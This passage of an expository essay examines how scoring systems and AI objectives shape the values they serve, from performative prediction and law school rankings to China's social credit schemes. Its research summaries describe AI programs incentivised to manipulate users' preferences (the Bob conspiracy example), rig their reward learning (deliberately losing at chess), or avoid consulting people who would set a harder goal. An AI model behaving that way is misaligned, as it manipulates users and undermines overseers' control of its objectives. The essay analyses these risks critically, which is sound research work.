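The other remedy is to update the objective as conditions change. This doesn't help if the machine might wreck an attribute omitted from its objective for a trivial gain, because the only safe instruction then is to switch off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" machine, which reduces something people value only when doing so increases the proxy. The person builds the proxy from the attributes where a small shift of resources would currently add most to utility. While the world stays close to its current state, any rise in this proxy also raises utility. The person then reassesses and chooses a new proxy.

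In the example, revenue and engagement are scarce at the start, so rewarding them is right. Once all four attributes reach 5, the person should stop rewarding them. With both remedies, the process is guaranteed to converge on the best possible state, but only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates, which is an argument for scheduled review. The guarantee also requires someone who knows what people value most at each point and can still change the objective.

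### Standards that rise by themselves

Under some rules, the standard changes automatically. Suppose a city pays a bonus to residents who beat last year's average number of daily steps by 10%, and everyone just meets the target each year. If the average starts at 6,000 steps, residents need 6,600 to earn the bonus in the first year and about 15,600 (6,000 × 1.1¹⁰) in the tenth, even though the council never voted to raise the target.

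Eventually people can't keep up, so the average stops rising and the standard settles 10% above what residents typically manage. At that level, only unusual people and cheats earn the reward. Cheats also raise the standard for everyone else. In the gaming model, the average score rises from 1.25 to 5 when faking becomes easy, so the following year's standard would be 5.5, and someone who cycles honestly could not reach it.

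If the standard depended on each person's own record, people would have a reason to hold back this year to get an easier standard next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A standard based on the average across a large city mostly avoids this problem because one resident's restraint barely changes the average, but that also means no resident can slow the escalation alone.

A bonus for the top 10% guarantees that most people lose, though it doesn't escalate by any set amount. If 1,000 travellers compete, 100 of them win, whether all 1,000 cut their emissions by half or none of them does anything. Travellers therefore have a reason to keep doing slightly more than one another. Whether this is bad depends on what they are competing in. A contest to drive less gives even the losers cleaner air. If the activity has little value of its own, the extra effort is mostly wasted, but anyone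 who stops making it still falls in the ranking.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo's example is the academic race for publications. A researcher who spends three years on one careful paper risks losing a job to a colleague who published six hasty ones, so academics may be unable to slow down even if they would all prefer fewer and better papers. Journals multiplied to print the extra work, and Cristianini and Scantamburlo see no justification for many of them except the mistaken belief that a high publication rate means science is productive.

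They also mention a bonus for moving towards the community's average behaviour. This would reward movement in either direction. A household that already uses much less energy than its neighbours could earn the bonus by using more, and if the average worsened, the rule would encourage the best households to get worse too.

Relative standards have the advantage of cancelling out events that affect everyone. Lahti's fixed quota would have paid people for staying at home during the pandemic. A bonus for travelling more cleanly than the average resident would not have, since everyone's travel fell at the same time. A council that knowingly adopts a relative standard for this reason has accepted that the standard will move. That movement is drift when the council wanted a particular level, such as 8,000 steps for people's health, and used the average only as a convenient way to express it.

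### Scores that alter the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's opening example, a bank judges an applicant to be risky and charges her a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which increases her risk of default.

Their framework replaces the usual fixed population with one that depends on the model in use. *D*(*θ*) is the population that results when people live under the decisions of a model with settings *θ*. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the population it has produced, so retraining it on new data would change nothing. A model is *performatively optimal* if it makes the smallest errors of any model when each is judged on the population it would produce.

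They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same algebra works for loans. Suppose that at a standard interest rate, 60% of high-risk borrowers and 40% of low-risk borrowers would default, and that the two groups are the same size. The bank charges more than the standard rate to borrowers whose predicted risk is above 50%, and less to those below it. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% raises the actual default rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

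The bank begins with old data and predicts that 60% of the high-risk group will default. The higher interest rate pushes defaults up to 62%. The bank retrains its model and predicts 62%, defaults rise to 62.4%, and after a few more rounds predictions and defaults both settle at 62.5%. In the low-risk group, they settle at 37.5%. The model is now stable, and its predictions match the bank's records. But the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 25. The bank's own decisions caused the extra five points, and its records don't distinguish them from the other twenty.

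The optimal model predicts that about 66.7% of the high-risk group will default, and about 63.3% then do. Although it exaggerates the risk, its average squared error is slightly smaller than the stable model's (0.2333 against 0.2344), because it makes the two groups more different and therefore easier to predict. The model is optimal only in minimizing the bank's errors, so a regulator who wanted fewer people in the high-risk group to default would have to write a different objective.

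Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the population, and if the formula for errors is smooth and has a sufficiently sharp minimum. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. They also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, as in the loan example. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can in general be far from optimal, and proposes methods for reducing the errors directly instead of waiting for retraining to settle.

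An auditor who tests only for accuracy may not notice any of this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain "computationally indistinguishable" from the true outcomes, meaning that no practical test of a given kind can tell the two apart. A credit score could therefore pass such tests and still cause some of the defaults it predicts. To find out how many, the auditor would need to see what happens when the bank treats similar borrowers differently.

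Performative prediction does not need to explain why people respond as they do. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, identifies this as the theory's main difference from models like the gaming example, which start from what each person wants. The theory assumes only that responses change smoothly, so it also covers people who are not trying to game anything, such as a borrower who can't afford the higher rate.

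The direction of the effect can be hard to predict. If a model forecasts burglaries in one district and the police send more patrols there, the patrols may deter burglars and make the forecast look wrong. But officers also record more offences where they spend more time. If the model learns from police records, the forecast may look right even if the district has no more crime than its neighbours.

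Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model produces the same population whenever the operator uses it. That leaves out the effects of a person's history. Someone who defaulted because of a high interest rate still has the default on her file after the bank corrects its model.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo are most concerned about this kind of lasting loop. If a person's score depends partly on the scores of the people she knows, her friends have a reason to drop her when her score falls. If they do, fewer people can recommend her for a job, and her score falls further. They quote the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who said that Germany's Schufa credit rating could be lower for someone who lived in a cheap neighbourhood or whose neighbours had bad credit.

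The same process can also help people who are already doing well. On eBay, a top rating can raise the average price a seller gets for the same item by about 3%. This is partly a success for the metric, since it gives sellers a reason to be reliable and helps buyers find reliable sellers. But an equally reliable newcomer doesn't get the extra 3% until she has built up her ratings.

How much such a loop widens a gap depends on its strength. In the loan example, each point of predicted difference creates another 0.2 points of real difference, so the gap levels off at 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, times its original size. If each point created a full point or more, the gap would keep widening until something outside the loop stopped it. Cristianini and Scantamburlo suggest that a national scoring system might produce a small elite far above everyone else, as happens with wealth, and that people might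 either get stuck in their rank or move up and down erratically. They think several separate scores would be safer than one combined score, because a setback in one area would be less likely to spread to others. These are conjectures, without any estimate of how strong the loops would be.

### The loop in law school rankings

Research on American law school rankings provides such an estimate. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked the schools every year since 1990. In the period covered by *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), the official formula weighted reputation among academics and lawyers at 40%, selectivity at 25%, graduates' success in finding jobs at 20% and faculty resources at 15%. Earlier research reviewed in the study found that new students' median score on the LSAT, the standard entrance test, alone explained 90% of the differences in overall rank. The ranking's stated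 goal was to measure the quality of legal education, but a dean who wanted to move up had good reason to concentrate on test scores.

Many deans appear to have drawn that conclusion. They told the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder in interviews that schools were putting much more weight on LSAT scores in admissions, spending more on marketing, and shifting scholarships from students who needed money to students with high marks. Some schools also gamed the figures by encouraging applications from people they were going to reject, which made them look more selective, and by giving temporary jobs to unemployed graduates to improve their employment statistics.

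Many administrators and professors agreed that the rankings had also given students more information and made schools more accountable. One dean who supported the rankings said that deans could once boast about their programmes, but "now it's harder to pull the wool over people's eyes". Only a minority thought that the benefits outweighed the harm. These people's own schools were in the ranking, so their opinions are weak evidence either way about the quality of teaching.

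To measure the loop, the study combined the rankings with application and admission data from 1996 to 2003. It first estimated how rank affects applicants by comparing each school with itself in other years, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as location. Among the top 50 schools, a rise of one place brought nearly 19 more applications and raised the proportion of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or more by about 0.13 percentage points. Schools that climbed accepted a slightly smaller share of their applicants, and more of those they accepted enrolled.

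The second step was to test whether better applicants improve a school's rank. Each additional percentage point of applicants with high scores raised a school's later rank by about half a place. Multiplying the two estimates gives the strength of the loop. A rise of one place leads to a further rise of about 0.07 places through the quality of applicants, so a school that climbs ten places can expect to climb roughly two-thirds of a place more. This loop is much weaker than the one in the loan example and far too weak to cause runaway change.

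The true figure could be higher or lower. The second step could not compare each school with itself, as the first did, so some unmeasured strength might explain both a school's good applicants and its good rank. The calculation also leaves out other routes, such as donors who prefer highly ranked schools. Earlier research, however, found no loop through reputation, the most heavily weighted route. Schools that fell in the ranking did not get lower reputation scores in the following year's survey.

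Even a weak feedback loop can turn chance into real differences. Law schools near the middle of the distribution have almost identical scores, so tiny changes in score reorder them, and about 68% of the top 50 changed rank each year. The boundary of the top group matters more, since schools in it received on average 125 more applications than schools in the tier below, after allowing for their fixed characteristics. A school that slips five places because its rivals' scores rose slightly can expect to lose more than 90 applications, even though its teaching has not changed.

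## What happens when the system changes the values it is meant to serve?

A law school dean who recruits for test scores to raise her school's ranking may still believe that other things matter more. The problem is harder to detect if the rankings change her mind. Some systems learn their objective from people's choices, ratings or survey answers, which they also shape. A city travel scheme that has to keep residents satisfied can succeed by improving the buses or by getting residents to expect less of them.

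In the second case, an auditor who compared the scheme with residents' present wishes would find nothing wrong. The council's goal and the formula would be unchanged, and the residents really would be satisfied. Anyone who objected would have to explain why the residents' earlier wishes still count.

### Reward functions that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward from one fixed function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", *θ*, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the program's actions can change *θ* as well as the world. If *s* is the state of the world and *a* the action, each step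 leads from

(*s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ) to (*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁), with a probability that depends on *a*ₜ.

The reward for that step depends on which *θ* is used to evaluate it, and the model, by design, does not specify which. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every *θ* the person could reach.

People's preferences also change without any program, so the model needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the program does nothing at every step. The *natural reward evolution* is how the person's preferences would then develop, with a probability for each possible path. A policy influences her if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best under it influences her, so that the program can't do as well without influencing her.

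Their main example is a man called Bob and a program that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob dislikes the theories and rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates the same material at +100. If the program stops, he returns to his old self. Counting inaction as 0, the totals over two steps depend on whose judgement the objective uses:

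| Whose judgement counts | Do nothing twice | Show theories twice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | 0 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −100 − 100 = −200 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

When outcomes are scored by Bob's current preferences, the two policies tie after two steps. With a third step, showing him the theories scores +100 in total, and each further step adds another 100. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to that of recommender systems that maximise clicks over time. Using his final preferences is worse, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion, so influencing him scores higher after a single step. Leaving him alone scores higher only under his initial preferences.

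The result for current preferences is fairly general. Carroll and colleagues prove it for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than any policy could achieve without it, a program that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to influence the person's preferences.

A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but adds others. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses readers' trust later, so a program that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. A city therefore couldn't solve the problem just by judging its operator on monthly results instead of ten-year ones, or the reverse.

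Serving a person's initial preferences can lock him into them, although it looks safer. If Bob already believes the theories when the program learns his preferences, the best policy for satisfying those preferences is to keep showing him the theories, and to convert him back if he later changes his mind by chance. Asking him again every year may not help, because if the program has kept him a believer, he will probably ask for more of the same.

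Serving a person's initial preferences can also create an incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him even while he rates each day at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. Besides the three in the table, they considered judging policies by the preferences the person would have had under inaction, forbidding any influence, looking only one step ahead, and picking one set of preferences as correct. The eighth allows a policy only if it meets two conditions. Every version of the person must find it at least as good as inaction, and no other policy that meets this first condition can be better for one version without being worse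 for another. In Bob's case, the eighth objective allows only inaction.

Each of the eight either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the program may do nothing in many settings. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can let the program act only where no version of the person would object, which favours inaction, or they can make contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. The examples are very simple, so they show that these failures are possible, not that they are common. But they also assume that the designer knows everyone's preferences and how they change, and a real designer would know less.

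### Objectives that the system cannot influence

A designer might instead try to keep the system from affecting what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out what this would require, using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if banking is the right career, and a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor if medicine is. The child treats the first answer as final.

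Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one only reveals the child's objective. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the objective by choosing whom to ask. Similarly, a system that learned a city's priorities from public consultations could choose its objective by choosing which district to consult.

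Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the right objective depends only on facts about the world that the learner is trying to discover. In symbols,

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*).

*R* is a possible objective, *h* is the history of what the learner has done and observed, and the sum runs over every possible world *μ*. The history affects only the last term, which represents the learner's beliefs about which world it is in. The learner's actions can improve those beliefs but can't change which objective is right in a given world.

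A weaker condition, being *unriggable*, requires only that the learner's actions leave the expected objective unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues show why this may not be enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays White or Black at chess, and the program is meant to be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. White's victory is still the objective half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

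Breaking the conditions can also make a program avoid learning. In a small simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but until the program asked one of them, it gave equal weight to doctor and banker. It never asked and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 (half of 10, minus a 0.1 penalty for moving). By the parents' standard it earned −0.1, while a program with an uninfluenceable objective earned 0.9. An operator who expects a consultation to produce a harder target has a similar reason not to hold one.

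Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened otherwise. For example, a program could be told to pursue whatever goal people would have written in an envelope in an hour's time if they had never turned the program on. The program can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is not evidence of what people would have written.

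To make the learning process unriggable, the designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If people can modify the process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy for incomplete objectives, which was to keep revising them, because the system could influence a council that can revise the goal. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a learning process could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

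Making the objective uninfluenceable would not protect people's values. A system with the fixed objective "Maximise the share of residents who report being content" could not change that objective, but it could still pursue it by making residents easier to satisfy. The designers also have to decide whose judgement of contentment counts.

### Today's preferences, later ones, or others

An earlier answer was to judge possible futures by the values people hold today. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposed that a powerful AI should build models of the people alive now, let each model explore a possible future, and ask it to rate that future between 0 and 1. The AI would aim for futures with high average ratings. Because the ratings would reflect only the people alive now, as they are now, the AI would gain nothing by altering those people or by creating new ones who were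 easy to please.

Hibbard did not want the AI to follow today's values forever, and asked whether anyone would want the present world run according to the "human prejudices of past centuries". He therefore wanted it to relearn people's values periodically, whether or not its current objective favoured doing so. This removes the motive to manipulate people, but the AI still changes them between updates as a side effect of its other actions, and at the next update it adopts their changed values as what they want.

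Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, estimate the cost of serving out-of-date values. They model people who each have a personal AI assistant, in a world where the values that work best keep changing. People learn from experience at a rate *w*. The assistant updates its picture of its user's values at a rate *λ*, and its influence pulls the user back towards that picture with strength *α*. If the best values move at a steady speed *v*, the user ends up behind them by

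lag = *v* × (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*).

At the paper's default settings (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05, *λ* = 0.1, *α* = 0.1), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence. Raising *α* to 0.4 increases the lag to 0.2. Faster updates reduce the lag, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that they may make the system oscillate in practice.

Users may not notice the problem because, in the model, they rely on an assistant as long as it agrees with them. Usage therefore stays high even when both the users and the assistant are out of date, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap". The lag can spread to institutions. If institutions follow people's values as fast as people learn, they move at half the speed of outside change when assistants have no influence, and at a third of that speed when *α* equals *λ*.

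Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's pull whenever its user falls behind. This requires someone to know which values the user should move towards. The model assumes that the world always changes in the right direction, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish useful adaptation from changes such as an erosion of human rights, which an attachment to older values could protect against. The model also describes assistants that each adapt to one person, so its numbers don't carry over to a scoring system that applies one rule to everyone.

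The remaining option is to use the preferences people would have had without the system. These can change over time, so the standard isn't fixed in the past, and the system can't improve its results by altering them. They would be hard to estimate, since nobody can observe the same country without its national scoring system, although a city could compare districts that adopted a system early with those that adopted it late. They also don't show what would be an improvement, because people left alone may come to want worse things. They are still the best of the three options for judging whether a system has succeeded, since satisfaction that the system produced by lowering people's standards doesn't count as success. They are less suitable for choosing the next goal, because people may have had good reasons to change their minds.

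### An experiment with scored communities

*Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation* (Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags, 2024) describes an experiment at the Technical University of Munich on how scores affect attitudes. It had 156 participants, mostly students, and the analysis covers the 148 who passed an attention check. They played in communities of four strangers, who were randomly paired again each round. Both players in a pair started with 10 units of money. The first could send any amount to the second, who received double that amount and decided how much to return. The amount sent measured trust, and the share returned measured trustworthiness. After each round there was a 95% chance of another.

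Each community played under one of three treatments. In the baseline, players saw no scores, and those who returned too little got a reminder to treat others fairly. In the other two, everyone began with 1,000 points and a standing of A, and players lost points if they returned less than the amount that would make the two players' payoffs equal. Someone who received 20 units and returned nothing lost about 38 points. Standings could fall as far as E, and the first player could look up the second player's standing before deciding how much to send.

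The two scoring treatments differed in transparency. In the opaque one, players knew only their standing. In the transparent one, they also saw their points and the range of points for each standing, and they were given hints about the penalties but not the exact formula.

| | No scores | Opaque scores | Transparent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players analysed | 47 | 50 | 51 |
| Average share returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
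| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
| Average range of earnings within a community, per round | 3.97 | 1.84 | 1.26 |

Opaque scores made people more trustworthy but no more trusting. Transparent scores increased both trust and trustworthiness, and the communities that had them also earned the most and shared their earnings most evenly. Scores also seem to have displaced some prejudice. In the baseline, players' age and ethnicity helped predict how much they trusted others, but they had no systematic effect among players who had looked up a partner's standing.

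People with low standings received less, especially when the scores were transparent. After allowing for players' earlier experiences and other characteristics, a partner with a C received 3.5 units less than a partner with an A under opaque scores, and 6.7 units less under transparent ones. Loefflad and colleagues suggest that players who understood the score felt more confident punishing others for a low one.

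In a survey after the game, players rated the transparent system as more legitimate, fairer in its procedures and more effective than the opaque one. Under opaque scores, players who had lost more of others' trust when their standing fell also thought the system less effective, and there was weaker evidence that they found it less legitimate and less fair. Loefflad and colleagues found no such link under transparent scores. People may accept a penalty more readily when they understand it. But most players in the transparent treatment kept their A, so few had reason to resent the system, and a real link would have been hard to detect.

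The experiment is small. Because players within a community affected one another, the three treatments compare 39 communities, not 148 independent people. Loefflad and colleagues asked for opinions only once, straight after the game, and never removed the scores to see how people would then behave. The results show that a score can change conduct and opinions of the scoring system, but they don't show whether it changes what people value.

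People's opinions of such a system can also depend on how well they do under it. Loefflad and Grossklags (2024), in *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions*, found that when a score has consequences in an unrelated part of life, people with good scores and people with bad ones disagree strongly about the system. An operator who gives most people good scores could therefore expect favourable survey results.

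### What people infer from an incentive

A reward can change behaviour for a reason that has nothing to do with its size, because people draw conclusions from the fact that someone thought it necessary. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, analyse this with a model in which each person decides whether to do something that benefits others, such as not polluting. Her gain from doing it is

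*v* × *e* − *c* + *y* + *μ* × (gain in reputation).

Here *v* is how public-spirited a person is, *e* reflects how much the action helps others, *c* is what it costs her, *y* is the official reward, and *μ* measures how much she cares about her image. Her reputation depends on what others infer about *v* from her conduct. The few who fail to do the right thing face stigma when almost everybody else does it, and the few who do it earn honour when almost nobody else does. Social pressure is weakest when both choices are common, so official rewards should usually be highest then.

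The government often knows more than citizens do about how other people behave. If it introduces a large reward for taking the bus, residents may conclude that few of their neighbours would do so unpaid. The norm then looks weaker, and people feel less pressure to follow it. A government that wants people to believe the norm is strong should therefore offer less than it otherwise would. If residents are instead unsure how harmful car traffic is, they may infer from a large reward that the harm is serious, and the government should offer more. In the model, these effects matter only when incentives are costly, since otherwise the government could set them at whatever level produced the conduct it wanted.

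Such inferences can also affect conduct that no one scores. Strong incentives in one area suggest that people are generally selfish, which weakens norms in areas that depend on social approval alone. An app that pays riders for every bus trip might make people a little less inclined to help a neighbour carry her shopping, though Bénabou and Tirole derive the effect from theory and don't estimate its size.

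They do cite experiments in support of the basic mechanism. In one, pairs of players faced penalties for shirking. Effort rose when the experimenters imposed the penalties. But when a third person who had watched an earlier round chose to impose them, players who had worked hard concluded that their partners were shirking and worked less. In another, mild penalties had no effect when the experimenters imposed them, but raised contributions to a shared fund when the players had voted for them.

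A scoring system makes conduct visible, which increases the reputation term. The model in *Digital Dystopia* implies that this helps when the conduct matters a great deal to others or when people seldom meet the same partner twice. When the conduct matters little and relationships are stable, people put too much effort into looking good, and scoring makes society worse off. This is a reason to be cautious about scoring minor good deeds among neighbours.

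All these effects work through beliefs about other people. Cristianini and Scantamburlo's claim that people may internalise their scores is stronger, because it would mean that the system had changed people's own standards. This could happen through a self-fulfilling prophecy, which *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) examines. A woman whose score marks her as unreliable may come to see herself that way and stop trying. But the fact that she stopped would not prove that she had internalised the score, since she might have decided that the reward was out of reach.

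A better test is what people do once the scoring stops. People who have cooperated under contracts or sanctions can end up less trusting and trustworthy afterwards than people who never faced enforcement. However, Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* reports that reputation systems can strengthen people's general trust, based on an online experiment that imitated a marketplace. Many social-regulation schemes combine a reputation with a material reward, so their lasting effect on trust could be positive or negative.

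### Laws and schools shape values too

Defenders of such a system can reply that every society shapes its members' values. Children learn to share at school, and drivers who once resented seat belts may come to think them sensible. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that advertisers, political campaigners, therapists and teachers already use people's openness to influence, some more ethically than others. They add that beneficial influence may be the main point of some AI systems, such as educational assistants.

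They also point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. Bob's numbers would fit a child who rates her first piano lesson at −100 and, once she can play, rates later ones at +100. Few people would want to protect her from the lessons. A rule based only on changes in ratings therefore could not distinguish teaching from manipulation.

One difference is the reason for the change. A piano teacher wants the child to be able to play, and the child's later enjoyment is a welcome result. Nothing in the objective of a system that maximises satisfaction favours making people more capable over making them less demanding. To tell the two apart, an auditor could ask whether the operator would still choose the policy if residents judged it by the preferences they would have had without it. Teaching people to read a bus timetable would probably pass this test,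 while a campaign to persuade them that an hourly bus is enough would probably fail.

Passing the test does not make influence legitimate, since a government can indoctrinate people sincerely. The usual defence of state schools is that the curriculum is public, that pupils also hear from parents, friends and books, and that former pupils can campaign to change what the school teaches. Where these safeguards are missing, people object to schools too. A scoring system can easily lack them. If it offers each person a different incentive, nobody can see what others receive or organise against it. If it controls access to housing or credit, people can't ignore it as they might an advertisement. Influence that depends on concealment, or that people can't refuse without losing something they need, is illegitimate even if it leads them to better values. Across a whole society, such influence may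 also weaken people's ability to object.

Requiring consent from every earlier version of a person would be too strict. It would have ruled out a good deal of moral progress, since people who gave up a prejudice often didn't want to beforehand. Approval given afterwards is too weak a test, because someone whose values the system had changed would give it gladly. If 80% of residents support a scheme after living under it for five years, the council can't tell from that figure alone whether they would have supported it otherwise.

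## Who can change the value function in systems that exist today?

The council in that example has the right to change its travel scheme, but in many existing systems some people have the right to change a rule while others control it.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's theory, real authority depends on information. A boss who hasn't studied a question will often accept the advice of a subordinate who has, so the subordinate has real authority over the decision while the boss keeps formal authority.

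Their basic model carries over easily to a city scheme. The operator proposes changes to the formula, and the council can accept or overrule them. With probability *E*, the council has studied a question closely enough to know what it wants, and it gets its way. If it hasn't but the operator has, which happens with probability *e*, the council accepts the operator's choice as better than a blind guess. The share of questions that the operator really decides is then

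(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the council has formal authority over every question but understands only one in five well enough to decide it, while the operator understands nine in ten. The operator then decides 72% of questions and the council 20%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough, and the formula stays as it is.

The council could raise *E* by hiring analysts, but an operator that expects the council to overrule it has less reason to look for improvements, so *e* falls. Aghion and Tirole examine other influences on a subordinate's real authority, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and multiple superiors. A scoring system can easily have all three, because its formula may contain hundreds of numbers, some of which need frequent updates, and several departments may share supervision.

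### China has no single national score

China's social credit system mostly consists of files on whether companies and people obey existing laws, together with blacklists for serious offenders and "red lists" for good conduct. The state does not give every citizen a score, although people often describe the system that way. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China, found that a universal personal score was not part of the original plan. In 28 model cities, the blacklists held just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of the cities' population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries were for people who could pay a debt or a court-ordered fine but refused.

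Companies have no single score either, according to a guide by the law firm CMS that covers developments up to April 2026. They receive separate ratings for tax, customs and other fields. The system's value function is therefore spread over many rules about which acts count, how long they count and what consequences they have, and different bodies write these rules.

The Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, set the system's general aims. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates the work with the People's Bank of China, the central bank. Ministries and other agencies keep lists in their own fields, and provinces and cities add their own rules. MERICS counted 47 institutions that help shape the system. The Party has the most formal authority over the system, but MERICS noted that Party organisations are exempt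 from it.

Instructions can take a long time to pass down this hierarchy. In March 2025, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidance that called for, among other things, reasonable and lawful rewards and punishments. Fourteen months later, the Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission in Chongqing forwarded it to local departments and neighbourhood offices in *关于转发《中共中央办公厅、国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见》的通知* (2026).

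Local officials also have room to interpret national rules. The city of Ningbo copied most of the national rules on environmental blacklists but added a clause covering any violation that its environmental department "believes" should be on the list. The department can therefore change what the system punishes without amending the rule.

### Suining's thousand points

One early pilot came much closer to the popular image. Suining was one of the most populous counties in the eastern province of Jiangsu and had the lowest income per person. Its officials partly blamed local customs, and the Party secretary, Wang Tianqi, set out to improve them. *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, reconstructs what followed.

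County officials consulted people by going door to door, holding public meetings and collecting 5,000 questionnaires, and they revised the plan 19 times. The county's Party committee issued the final documents in September 2009. A blogger quoted in Global Voices' *China county citizens subject to moral appraisal* (2010) could find neither a law authorising the scheme nor a vote on it by the local people's deputies.

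Everyone started with 1,000 points. People lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy or clashing with urban-management officers, whose duties include policing street vendors. They lost 50 for theft or traffic offences and 100 for spreading misinformation or libel. Anyone above 970 received an A and anyone below 600 a D, and the county planned to use the grades when deciding on licences, public contracts and welfare.

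These numbers showed the county's priorities. Libel counted as twice as bad as theft. One clash over a vegetable stall dropped a resident from 1,000 points to 965 and out of the top grade. Another blogger pointed out that many of the offences, such as spitting or selling goods in the wrong place, were typical of poor people.

The county began collecting data in January 2010. The rules called for waiting until the end of the first quarter, but officials published interim results in March to encourage participation. They printed names, addresses and scores on the front page of the local newspaper. They also gave interviews to the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, an investigative newspaper, which published a scathing article that set off wider coverage. An editor at Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote on his blog that ordinary people would face heavy penalties for tiny mistakes while officials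 who broke the law lived comfortably.

The county defended itself in a 10,000-word article and stopped giving interviews by April. Knight found that it reformed the scheme, removing the deductions for a handful of activities, and kept the precise changes secret from the media. English-language accounts usually say that it abandoned the scheme. Many accounts also say that it dropped the A-to-D grades, but the secrecy makes this hard for an outsider to confirm. Public criticism changed the formula within weeks, which no formal check had done, but it also led officials to stop explaining the formula.

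Something similar happened ten years later in Suzhou, another city in Jiangsu. On 3 September 2020 the city added a "civility code" to the app that residents used for their pandemic health status. The code gave each user 1,000 points and rated their conduct in traffic and their volunteering. The city had withdrawn the code by 14 September, when Global Voices published *A Chinese city withdraws ‘civility code’ following online criticism* (2020).

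### Taking penalties away from the cities

The central government has since tried to limit what local officials can do with such scores. In 2019 the NDRC ordered that local points systems could reward people but not penalise them, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*. MERICS found that the surviving city schemes were voluntary, like airline loyalty programmes, and that few people joined. In Xiamen, about 5% of residents had activated an account.

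The order may not have reached everywhere. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, describes a place it calls "Meritown", where every adult has a score tied to their national identity number. Of the 389 scoring rules, 124 reward good conduct and 265 punish bad conduct. A local office runs the scheme under the Party secretary and the mayor, and residential committees report on matters as small as how people dispose of their rubbish. If those 265 rules are still in force, Meritown's leaders have kept the real authority to enforce them without the formal authority to do so.

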